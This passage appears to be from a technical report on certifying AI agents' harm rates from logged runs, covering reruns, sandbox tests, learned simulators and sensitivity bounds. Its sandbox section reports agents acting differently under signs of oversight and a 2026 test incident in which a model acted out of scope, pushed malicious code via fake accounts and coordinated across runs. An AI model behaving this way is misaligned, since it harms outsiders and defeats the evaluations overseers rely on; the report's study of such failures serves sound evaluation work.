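The first section gave two of the assumptions, that only the declared change occurs and that nothing reacts to it in advance. The analyst must also be able to recompute both gates' decisions from recorded inputs. The restored copy must give the agent the same files, context and remaining budget, and must lead to the same distribution of outcomes as the live system. The formula for the number of reruns also requires the runs to be independent.

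Zhao and colleagues could check little beyond the restored files. In an early version, the check failed in all ten trials that restored a state from later in a run. All 3,961 restorations in the main experiment passed. A copy of a file system doesn't include the colleague who needed the deleted directory or the customer who received the email, so the developer has to define harm as something that can be observed in the copy.

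The log also can't confirm assumptions about what happens after a gate stops a run. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no harm follows a stop and predicted a harm rate of 0.039; the rate in live runs was 0.030. But the gate stopped 372 of the 1,000 logged runs before any harm, and in deployment a person or another agent might take over the task. If harm then followed with probability $p$, the harm rate would be $0.039 + 0.372p$, which exceeds 0.10 once $p$ is above about 16%.

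For a stopping gate, the log must also show when harm occurred. Leaving out this field raised the lowest certifiable ceiling from 0.064 to 0.159, as described earlier. It also raised the ceiling from 0.051 to 0.111 in a repetition with 1,000 runs, and from 0.253 to 0.353 with the larger agent.

The longer the runs, the more of them need to be rerun. In a log of 600 runs with up to 40 steps, the share that a retry gate would have left unchanged fell from 77% after the first step to 57% by the end. At that point, the log alone could only place harm between 0.043 and 0.473. A developer who expects to tighten a gate later should collect the log under the most permissive gate that is safe, since a log collected under a strict gate lacks the actions that a looser one would have let through.

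Given the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all 99 logged runs in the test, but the new model reproduced none. A developer who changes the model therefore can't rerun just the few places where a gate intervenes. The new model has to start each run from the beginning, unless the analyst can weight the old runs or accept wide bounds. Importance weighting is less strict than replay because it requires the two models to share possible actions, but not to produce exactly the same text.

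### Choosing where to spend a limited number of tests

When every new run costs money, the developer should spend the runs on what the log lacks. Li and colleagues, whose measure of "audit blind spots" the previous section used, turn that measure into a plan for collecting data, which they call CAD. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of the new agent's steps in which it is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps counting for less. Let $q(s,a)$ be the same share in the log and the new test runs combined. CAD chooses the tests that minimize

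$$\Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)} = 1 + \chi^2(d \,\|\, q).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is zero when the combined data match the new agent's behaviour exactly. Li and colleagues prove that, if the analyst can estimate $d$ and $q$ well enough, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times $\Psi/n$, where $n$ is the total number of runs.

In the running example, $\Psi$ is 1.33 for the log alone. Given 1,000 test runs, CAD would have the test agent delete in 900 of them. Adding the 200 logged deletions gives 1,100 deletions in 11,000 runs, which is exactly the new agent's rate of 10%. $\Psi$ falls to 1, and the standard error falls from 0.40 to about 0.17 percentage points. These tests would cause about 255 extra harms on live systems, so they should be run in a sandbox.

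With several steps, an auditor can't place tests wherever the data are thin. To observe what happens when an agent with production access deletes a database, the test agent must first obtain that access. CAD therefore requires the planned visits $x(s,a)$ to satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting situations, $P$ gives the probability of each next situation, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. The equation requires the visits to a situation to equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Saved states would loosen this constraint by letting a test start in the situation of interest.

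The auditor doesn't know $P$ at first, so CAD works in rounds, usually three. In each round, it estimates $P$ from the data so far, predicts which situations the new agent would reach, chooses a test policy and runs it. For an action that nobody has tried, CAD starts by treating every next situation as equally likely. The first round's plan for a dangerous action can therefore depend on this assumption, which later rounds replace with observations.

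Li and colleagues tested CAD on Gridworld (navigation on a small grid), LunarLander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and driving logs from Waymo. CAD gave more accurate estimates than the logs alone or other ways of choosing the tests. None of these experiments involved a language-model agent. CAD needs a manageable list of situations, or a way to group them, and assumes that the current situation and action determine the chances of what comes next. Such a list may not exist for an agent whose next step depends on thousands of tokens of context. CAD also assumes that the tests start from the same distribution of situations as the log and that actions lead to the same responses and outcomes, so a sandbox must reproduce all of these.

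CAD's criterion for choosing tests counts visits and ignores consequences, so a harmless blind spot gets as many tests as a dangerous one of the same size. For stability, CAD's final estimate also adds a small constant to the denominator of every weight. This lowers the weights and therefore the estimated harm, most strongly where the combined data are still thin. Li and colleagues bound only the mean squared error, so the analyst still has to compute an upper limit on harm for the certificate.

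### Whether sandbox results carry over

A sandbox test can include any action the developer cares about, but its result applies to deployment only if the test resembles deployment. The starting state alone can make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues had one agent work on a task for up to seven steps before a second agent took over. The second agent broke a rule in 11.5% of 1,600 runs. It broke a rule in 17.8% of runs when it was tested alone in a clean workspace, because the first agent's changes were missing. The rate was about 11.8% when the test started from a saved copy of the first agent's work.

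The clean start overstated harm here but could as easily understate it elsewhere. Testing the agents separately also missed how often they failed together. Both broke a rule in 8.5% of the relays, while multiplying their individual rates would give 2%.

Agents may also act differently if they notice signs of oversight. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with a stopping gate under two prompts, one that announced the gate and one that didn't mention it. The gate ended 181 runs when announced and 153 when not. Ten runs caused harm in each condition. The experiment can't show whether the agent anticipated the gate or just responded to a different prompt, but either would make a log of the unannounced runs a poor guide to the announced ones. Test results apply only when the signs of oversight in deployment also occurred in testing.

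An agent that suspects it is being tested could badly distort a certificate. Suppose the new agent in the running example suspects a test in 80% of sandbox runs and deletes only 2% of the time in those runs. In the other 20%, it deletes 10% of the time, as it would in deployment. The sandbox would give a harm rate of 2.0% instead of 3.9%. Using only the runs in which the agent expressed no suspicion would fix this only if the agent's stated reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, and if the tasks that raised no suspicion are as dangerous as the rest.

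#### A test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate testing from reality. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing advanced models' hacking ability by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no resulting harm.

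AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so its sandbox had one of the drawbacks of a live trial. The rate of 9 in 43 does not estimate harm in ordinary use, because the task was to attack a network and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. A certificate for an agent with those safeguards would need tests that include them.

The runs weren't fully independent either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a Mythos 5 agent that published its account credentials so that agents in other runs could use them, and later left those agents instructions for coordinating. The bounds in the first section assume independent runs, so they would be too narrow for tests whose agents can cooperate. Cutting off the internet and giving each run separate storage would protect outsiders and help keep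 the runs independent.

The same article quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the software project, was probably real, but still concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this pattern in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

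An analyst therefore can't dismiss harm in a test just because the agent wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If it is awareness, a low harm rate in these tests would not carry over to deployment.

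#### Checking the sandbox against the log

A developer can test a sandbox by running the old agent in it, because the log shows how that agent behaves in deployment. In the running example, 2,000 sandbox runs should contain about 40 deletions, about 30% of which should cause harm. If there are 20 deletions or 65, the sandbox has changed the agent's behaviour. If there are 40 but only two cause harm, the sandbox probably leaves out something that makes deletions damaging. The comparison is fairest if the tasks and starting states are a random sample from real use, which the developer can draw from the log if it holds the agent's full input.

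Passing this check is evidence that the sandbox is reliable for the old agent and for actions in the log, but the new agent might be better at recognising a test. The check also can't show whether the sandbox responds realistically to actions the old agent never took, and testing those actions may be the reason for building it.

### Simulators learned from the log

A developer can run the new agent in a simulator trained on the log, also called a world model, and count the predicted outcomes. This requires no new contact with real systems. ADWM, the simulator by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, ranked agents well.

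ADWM compresses each logged observation, such as a web page, into a short list of numbers. A diffusion model then learns to predict the next observation from the history and the agent's action. To make each prediction, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in 50 steps. The agent under test reads a translation of the prediction and chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats. Other parts of ADWM predict the reward and whether the run has ended. Liu and colleagues trained ADWM on 256 to 744 logged runs per benchmark and estimated each agent's score from 32 or 64 simulated runs per random seed.

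The simulated scores were far from the true ones. The table compares each new agent with a version that took only random actions. The scores measure task success, and the logs contained few successes, just as a safe agent's log contains few harms.

| Benchmark | New agent: true score | New agent: simulated | Random actions: true score | Random actions: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
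| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks), first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In ALFWorld, random actions never succeeded in 72 real runs, but the simulator gave them a score of 0.778, almost the same as the second agent's. Small differences between simulated scores can rank agents correctly without giving a usable harm rate. A simulator with errors of 0.3 or more can't show that an agent stays below a ceiling of 0.05.

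Missing coverage makes the problem worse. ADWM's action list contains at most 256 actions, all taken from the log, so a command the old agent never issued has no entry of its own. Simulated runs start from logged observations, and the model learns to generate responses like the logged ones. Like the fitted outcome models in the previous section, it will predict an outcome for a deletion even if the log contains no deletions.

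The usual checks on a trained model don't detect such errors. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the model's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its final estimates. Held-out logged runs also have the same gaps as the training runs, so they can't be used to test the model's predictions about the missing actions.

There is also a flaw in the derivation. ADWM aims to generate runs $\tau$ from

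$$q(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of logged runs. Liu and colleagues state that this equals the new agent's distribution if $p$ is exact. But $p$ already contains the old agent's action probabilities, so the product includes both agents' probabilities where it should include only the new agent's. In the simulation, the new agent still picks its own actions, so the error enters through the simulated responses. They lean towards situations in which the two agents would act alike. A harm certificate depends most on the situations in which they differ.

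Liu and colleagues tested agents that differed substantially from the ones in the logs, but they say their experiments don't cover agents whose behaviour is entirely outside the logged data. They suggest using the simulator to rank agents, then doing a few real runs on the best candidates or the closest comparisons. A developer seeking a harm certificate could similarly use a simulator to propose situations for testing, and base the certified rate on reruns or sandbox tests of those situations.

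## Testing the assumptions and bounding what cannot be tested

Reruns and sandbox tests add evidence about actions missing from the log, but a certificate still depends on assumptions about the log itself. The log can refute some of these assumptions and make others more or less plausible, but it provides no evidence about the rest.

| Assumption | What the log can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded propensities are right | Refute it | Average weight, calibration |
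| The old agent could take every action the new one may take | Refute it | Average weight, stored alternative tokens |
| No run is missing | Refute it, given a separate count of starts | Comparison of the two counts |
| Nothing hidden affected both action and harm | Make it more or less plausible | Past deployments, negative controls |
| Future use will resemble logged use | Make it more or less plausible | Comparison across periods and environments |
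| An action that never occurred would do little damage | Nothing | Reruns, sandbox tests |

*Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (Saco, 2026) similarly separates auditable from substantive assumptions in experiments that adjust their assignment probabilities as data arrive. An assumption is auditable if stored records can be used to check it, such as that the platform logged the probability it used. Substantive assumptions, such as that one person's treatment has no effect on another person, need other support.

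Passing a test never proves an assumption, even an auditable one, because the fault may be too small for the test to detect. In the running example, suppose the log records a 2.2% chance of deletion when the true chance is 2%. A test on 10,000 runs with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the error about 70% of the time, and the estimated harm rate would be 3.6% instead of 3.9%. A certificate should therefore state the smallest fault that each test could reliably detect.

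### Weights that should average one

If the propensities are right and coverage holds, the importance weights average one for any new policy. If the log records the destructive command's raw 4% instead of its true 2%, as in an earlier example, the average weight is

$$0.02 \times \frac{0.10}{0.04} + 0.98 \times \frac{0.90}{0.96} = 0.969.$$

The standard error over 10,000 runs is 0.0022, so the average is about 14 standard errors below one.

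The test has a blind spot, however. With two possible actions, the average weight differs from one by

$$\frac{(\mu-\hat\mu)(\pi-\hat\mu)}{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the true probability of deletion, $\hat\mu$ the recorded one and $\pi$ the new agent's. This is zero if the new agent's probability equals the recorded one. For a new agent that deletes in 4% of runs, every weight would be exactly one, and the estimate would be 1.6% instead of the true 2.2%. The analyst can avoid this by also computing the average for policies invented for the test.

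Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) did this in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, using 103 million advertising banners that each showed one to six products. They invented policies that mixed the logging policy with a uniformly random one in varying proportions. Under the fully random policy, the average weight was 0.982 ± 0.012 (99% interval) for one-product banners and 0.931 ± 0.048 for two-product banners. Both intervals exclude one, but they rely on a normal approximation that was doubtful because the weights had such heavy tails. For banners with three or more products, they found the intervals unreliable whenever the invented policy differed much from the logging policy, and they used only one-product banners in their main comparison.

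A low average weight can therefore mean wrong propensities, missing coverage, lost runs or just a sample that happened to miss a few very large weights. For agents with long runs, testing each decision separately is better, because the ratio for a single decision also averages one and varies far less than the product of the ratios over a run.

### Calibration against frequencies

A calibration test groups decisions by their recorded probability and checks whether the agent took the action that often. At the faulty recorded probability of 4%, the log should contain about 400 deletions, but it contains 200. For a single yes-or-no decision, this is the same comparison as the weight test. Calibration is more informative when the recorded probabilities vary, because grouping can reveal opposite errors that cancel in an overall average. Saco recommends merging groups that are too small and notes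 that the test can reveal severe logging faults but cannot certify that the logging was correct.

Grouping by recorded probability can still hide errors. Suppose the log records a 4% probability of deletion for every run, but the true probability is 2% on one server and 6% on another. If the servers handle equally many runs, the log contains the expected 400 deletions. Grouping by server would show 100 and 300 deletions, instead of the 200 each expected from the recorded probability. The analyst should therefore repeat the test for every recorded feature that might matter, such as server, model version, permission mode and customer. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

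Calibration checks are least reliable for rare actions, which have the largest weights. If the log records a probability of 0.04% for a command and the true probability is 0.02%, the analyst expects four instances in 10,000 runs and sees about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither test can detect a hidden confounder when the propensities are correct given the logged data, as in the earlier example with scratch and production systems.

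Other diagnostics have the same weakness if they use those propensities. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes a screen based on effective sample size, meant to flag unreliable estimates. When the analysis used one constant propensity for everyone, the screen ranked the worst cases as the safest. It scored 0.05, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the situations with the most extreme true propensities had both the highest apparent effective sample size (66% of the data) and the largest error.

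### Known results, negative controls and other environments

An analyst can also test the whole method by predicting a result that is already known. Suppose the developer had previously deployed another agent that worked without the system prompt and deleted in 5% of all runs. The weighting method, applied to the log with the missing prompt, predicts a harm rate of 2.5% for that agent. The live rate would have been 4.1%, so the comparison would expose the hidden confounder.

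This depends on which past agent the developer uses. If the past agent had read the same prompt and deleted in 9.5% of runs on scratch systems and 0.5% on production systems, its true deletion rate would have matched the predicted 2.5%. The method would pass the test but still fail for a new agent that works without the prompt. The past agent should therefore differ from the old agent in the same way the new agent does.

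The analyst should also decide beforehand what counts as a match, because a small comparison may find no significant difference between two very different rates. Zhao and colleagues required the 90% interval for the difference to lie within a preset margin, which ranged from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Those margins would be too wide for the running example, where the estimate is only 1.1 points below the ceiling.

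A negative control is an outcome that the action cannot have affected. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) suggests treating a variable from before the action as if it were the outcome. The true effect on it is zero, so an estimate clearly different from zero shows that the adjustment has failed. For example, suppose a staffing database shows that an engineer is on call for 90% of production systems, 10% of scratch systems and 50% of systems overall. The share is 14% among the logged deletions after reweighting with the recorded 2% probability. Deleting a directory cannot change who was on call beforehand, so the old agent must have chosen its targets using information that the log lacks.

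The analyst can then add the staffing variable to the analysis, which removes part of the confounding. But if the database had recorded something unrelated to the type of system, such as the directory's language setting, the test would have passed. A failed control also doesn't show how large the error in the harm rate is, or even whether the hidden information affects harm.

The unannounced gate was the negative control in Zhao and colleagues' experiment on announcing a gate. Predictions from the log matched the runs with the unannounced gate, so a general fault in the replay probably didn't cause the mismatch in the runs with the announced gate.

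Comparing environments can also reveal hidden differences. Suppose two customers supply 5,000 runs each. Production systems account for 80% of the first customer's runs and 20% of the second's, but the log doesn't record this.

| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 46 | 154 |
| Harmful deletions | 18 | 42 |
| Harm after a deletion | 39% | 27% |

The deletion rates differ by far more than chance would explain if the agent and its input were the same. The difference in harm is only about 1.5 standard errors, so a test of harm alone would probably pass. If both customers had the same mix of systems, neither comparison would show a difference.

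### Why the log alone cannot rule out hidden confounding

Each run has two possible outcomes, one if the agent deletes and one if it doesn't, but the log records only the outcome of the action the agent took. Two worlds can have the same visible inputs, the same frequency of each action and the same harm after each action taken, yet differ in what deletion would have done in the runs where the agent chose the safe option. In the first world, it would have been just as harmful as in the runs where the agent did delete. In the second, the agent avoided deletion precisely where it would have done more harm. Because those deletions never happened, the two worlds produce logs with exactly the same distribution.

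A test that uses only the log must therefore reject equally often in both worlds. If it gives a false alarm in at most 5% of logs from the first world, it detects the confounder in at most 5% of logs from the second. Collecting more runs doesn't help, since the distributions stay identical. In *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, Tan (2023) proves a version of this for two successive decisions, showing that any pattern of hidden influence that satisfies certain averaging constraints is compatible with the observed data.

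Negative controls get around this argument only by also assuming that the hidden factor affects the control variable. Saved token probabilities and the coin flips of Sawarni and colleagues get around it by design, because the analyst knows how the random choice was made and doesn't need to infer it from the log.

Outside evidence can also test for confounding directly. If the developer restored 50 randomly chosen situations from the example and ran a deletion in each, about 32 would end in harm, compared with the 15 predicted from the log. In a related setting, where users choose their own model, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* proves that a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with replays of each model on stored inputs, is enough to identify each model's value. The ordinary log then only makes the estimate more precise. But the proof covers single responses and fails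 when hidden user information affects later inputs, as it can in a long agent run.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

When the analyst can neither rule out a hidden factor nor randomise, sensitivity analysis shows how strong the factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Tan, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores* (2006), introduced what later work calls the marginal sensitivity model. It limits how much a hidden factor $u$ can change the odds of an action, compared with the odds given the visible input alone:

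$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(a \mid x,u)\,/\,(1-\mu(a \mid x,u))}{\mu(a \mid x)\,/\,(1-\mu(a \mid x))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Larger values allow more.

Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, turn this into limits on each run's importance weight. The largest weight that the model allows is

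$$W_{\max} = \pi(a \mid x)\left[1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{\mu(a \mid x)} - 1\right)\right].$$

In the running example, this is $0.1(1 + 49\Gamma)$ for a deletion and $0.9(1 + 0.0204\,\Gamma)$ for a safe choice. Harmful deletions make up 0.6% of the logged runs and harmful safe choices 0.98%. If every harmful run gets its largest weight, the harm rate is

$$0.006 \times 0.1(1+49\Gamma) + 0.0098 \times 0.9(1+0.0204\,\Gamma) = 0.0094 + 0.0296\,\Gamma.$$

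At $\Gamma = 1$ this is the usual 3.9%. It reaches the 5% ceiling at

$$\Gamma = \frac{0.05-0.0094}{0.0296} \approx 1.37.$$

At that point, deletions would cause harm in 41% of the runs where the old agent didn't delete, instead of the 30% seen in the log. The weights of the harmless runs fall so that all the weights still average one. This is possible here up to $\Gamma = 2.33$. For larger values, the averaging constraint lowers the bound, and the bounds in the table include this reduction.

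| $\Gamma$ | Old agent's probability of deleting, depending on the hidden factor | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 1.1 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.37 | 1.5% to 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.2% to 17% | 10.2% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 12.5% |

These figures do not include sampling error. With the normal approximation, the 95% upper limit reaches 5% when $\Gamma$ is only about 1.13. The empirical Bernstein limit is above 5% even without a hidden factor.

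### Judging whether the factor is plausible

Tan describes two ways to use such a result. An analyst can report the smallest factor that overturns the conclusion, or decide which factors are plausible and check whether the conclusion survives all of them. Tan warns that the second can be enormously difficult, because what counts as a large factor depends on what the log already contains. A factor of 1.37 would be large if the log were missing only a timestamp from the agent's input, but small if it were missing the system prompt.

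The earlier examples all correspond to factors above 1.37. The factor is about 2 for the terminal banner that moved the old agent's deletion rate between 1% and 3%, 3.8 for the reviewers who stopped 80% of harmful deletions, and about 10 for the prompt that distinguished scratch from production systems.

A developer who still has the old model can measure plausible factors by writing several versions of the missing text, running the model with each and comparing the odds of the risky action. Another approach is to leave a recorded field out of the analysis on purpose. If knowing the customer's industry changes the odds of a deletion by a factor of 1.5, it would be hard to argue that everything unrecorded matters less. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) takes its benchmark from a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random. It examines how far the factor can rise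 before the sensitivity bounds become wider than those the random assignment supports.

Hidden confounding by a small factor can explain a result even when the data are well recorded. Tan analysed 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom received a heart catheter. The data included 75 variables chosen by specialists, and the final propensity model passed a balance check on them. After adjustment, estimated 30-day survival was 64.0% with the catheter and 69.2% without it. At a factor of 1.5, hidden differences between the patients could explain the whole gap.

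The same factor can cover errors in the propensities, because Ek and colleagues define it as the distance between the true odds and the odds in the analyst's model, whatever the cause. Recording a probability of 2% as 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04, so the factor would need to be at least that large.

### Confounding at one step or at every step

In long runs, it matters a great deal whether a hidden factor affects one decision or all of them, because the bias can grow with every confounded decision, as it did in the toy example from Namkoong and colleagues. They also derive bounds for confounding at a single known step, and give the example of a doctor who makes the first decision using unrecorded information and then follows a standard protocol. A similar case for an agent would be a person who chooses the permission mode at the start of a run and then leaves the agent to work from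 logged inputs.

Their factor compares the odds under two values of the hidden variable, whereas Tan's compares the odds under each value with the average. A factor of 1.37 in Tan's model can therefore correspond to a factor of up to 1.88 in theirs.

A crude bound multiplies the weight of every harmful run by the factor. In the running example, this would lower the threshold from 1.37 to 1.28. Namkoong and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by keeping the outcomes of logged actions fixed and searching only over the possible outcomes of the other actions. They compute it by fitting a regression that penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other.

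The new bound was tested in a simulation of sepsis treatment with five decisions, where a hidden illness affected only the first choice of antibiotics. The true confounding factor was 5. The new bound supported the correct conclusion, that immediate antibiotics were better, up to an assumed factor of 5.6, while the crude bound stopped supporting it at 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, standard methods rated the worse of two treatment plans higher even though the confounding factor was only 2. The new bound showed that this apparent advantage could be due entirely to confounding.

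A conclusion that fails under confounding at one step will also fail when several steps are confounded, but passing the one-step analysis doesn't show that a conclusion would survive confounding at several steps. If all ten decisions in a run could be confounded, the crude bound would raise the factor to the tenth power. An estimate of 3.9% would then stay below 5% only if the factor at each step were below about 1.025.

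Newer work gives tighter bounds for several steps. Tan's 2023 paper allows a separate factor at each decision and derives the exact worst case, but only for fixed sequences of yes-or-no actions, whereas an agent chooses its next action based on what it has just read. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sharp bounds for long runs with a memoryless confounder, and a method that subtracts the hidden factor's worst-case effect from the value at each step. A system prompt that influences every decision in a run is not memoryless, so those bounds wouldn't cover it.

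### Bounds on severe losses

An average harm rate counts the loss of one file the same as the loss of a database. Ek and colleagues instead bound the loss in the next run, at any chosen level of confidence. For each candidate limit, their method gives runs with smaller losses their lowest possible weights and runs with larger losses their highest. It also reserves some weight for the future run, which might be worse than any in the log. In simulations with a known past policy, the limits were slightly higher than necessary but valid at every confidence level. The ordinary weighted estimate underestimated the largest losses.

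A 95% limit means that the next run's loss will stay below it with 95% probability, averaged over the logs the developer might have collected. It doesn't give 95% confidence that the long-run rate of large losses is below 5%, which is the kind of guarantee a harm-rate certificate provides. Ek and colleagues recommend reporting the limits for several values of $\Gamma$, up to the value at which the limits no longer exclude the worst possible loss.

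### Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden factor

Worst-case bounds drop the limit on $\Gamma$ altogether. In the running example, the old agent chose the safe option in 98% of runs, and without further assumptions a deletion in those runs might have caused harm always or never. The same applies to the safe choice in the 2% of runs where the agent deleted. The new agent's harm rate then lies between 0.9% and 12.5%. The width of this range is

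$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,(1-\mu(a)) = 0.10 \times 0.98 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 11.6\%,$$

and more runs would not reduce it. With ten independent decisions of this kind per run, the range would be about 71 percentage points wide.

Ignoring sampling error, these bounds would support certifying a harm rate of at most 15%, but not one of at most 5%. They can also rule out some simulators. If a simulator trained on the log predicts a harm rate of 20%, it must be wrong, but a prediction of 6% could be right or wrong.

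*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) derives bounds for sequential decisions that hold under any hidden confounding. Such bounds can sometimes rank policies even when they are too wide to certify one. In a two-step example from *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), treating at both steps was better than the other three fixed plans, even after allowing for confounding, because its interval dominated theirs.

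### Adding the allowances

A certificate has to hold when several faults occur together, and how their allowances combine depends on the kind of fault. Errors in the odds multiply, so if the recorded odds may be wrong by a factor of 1.1 and a hidden confounder may change them by another factor of 1.2, the analyst needs a $\Gamma$ of 1.32. Numerical errors in the weights multiply the limit itself, while missing runs and imperfect sandbox copies add percentage points to it. For chance errors, the analyst divides the permitted error probability among the separate limits.

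The table applies small allowances to the running example, using the normal approximation.

| Allowance, added in turn | Upper limit on harm |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 4.55% |
| Hidden factor with $\Gamma$ = 1.05 | 4.73% |
| Weights up to 1% too small | 4.78% |
| Two missing runs, each counted as a harmful deletion | 4.88% |

The agent still passes. With five missing runs instead of two, the limit would be 5.04% and it would fail. Each missing run raises the limit so much because it could have been a harmful deletion, which has a weight of more than 5.

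The total is cautious because the faults are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. An analyst could justify a smaller total with evidence about how the faults occur together, but not by assuming that they cancel out. The analyst should also avoid counting a fault twice, for example by allowing for a propensity error both in $\Gamma$ and in the weights.

### When to refuse a certificate

The analyst should refuse the certificate if a test has refuted an assumption and nobody has found and repaired the cause. Dividing the weights by their average makes them pass without repairing the cause. The analyst should also refuse it if the upper limit exceeds the ceiling at any value of $\Gamma$ the analyst considers plausible, or if the result depends on an action for which neither the log nor any other test provides evidence.

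In the running example, a log with correctly saved probabilities and complete records could support a certificate under the normal approximation, provided no person or other outside influence intervened between the model's choice and the action. If the probabilities were estimates and the log lacked the system prompt, the analyst would have to argue that the prompt never moved the deletion rate outside a range of about 1.8% to 2.2%. Few developers could defend that claim, so the certifier should refuse the certificate.

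A refusal to certify is more useful if it names the missing evidence. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier for tool-using agents that issues either a certificate or a refusal that identifies the missing assumption, so an auditor can replay the decision. Its test set includes cases in which a hidden confounder makes a harmful action look beneficial in the log. A verifier that refuses to issue a harm certificate could request 50 reruns of a deletion, the missing prompts or a small randomised trial.

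Namkoong and colleagues warn that passing a sensitivity analysis can also make people overconfident, because its bounds hold only if the real confounding is no stronger than assumed. For high-risk uses, they recommend confirming the result in a limited live evaluation before wide deployment.
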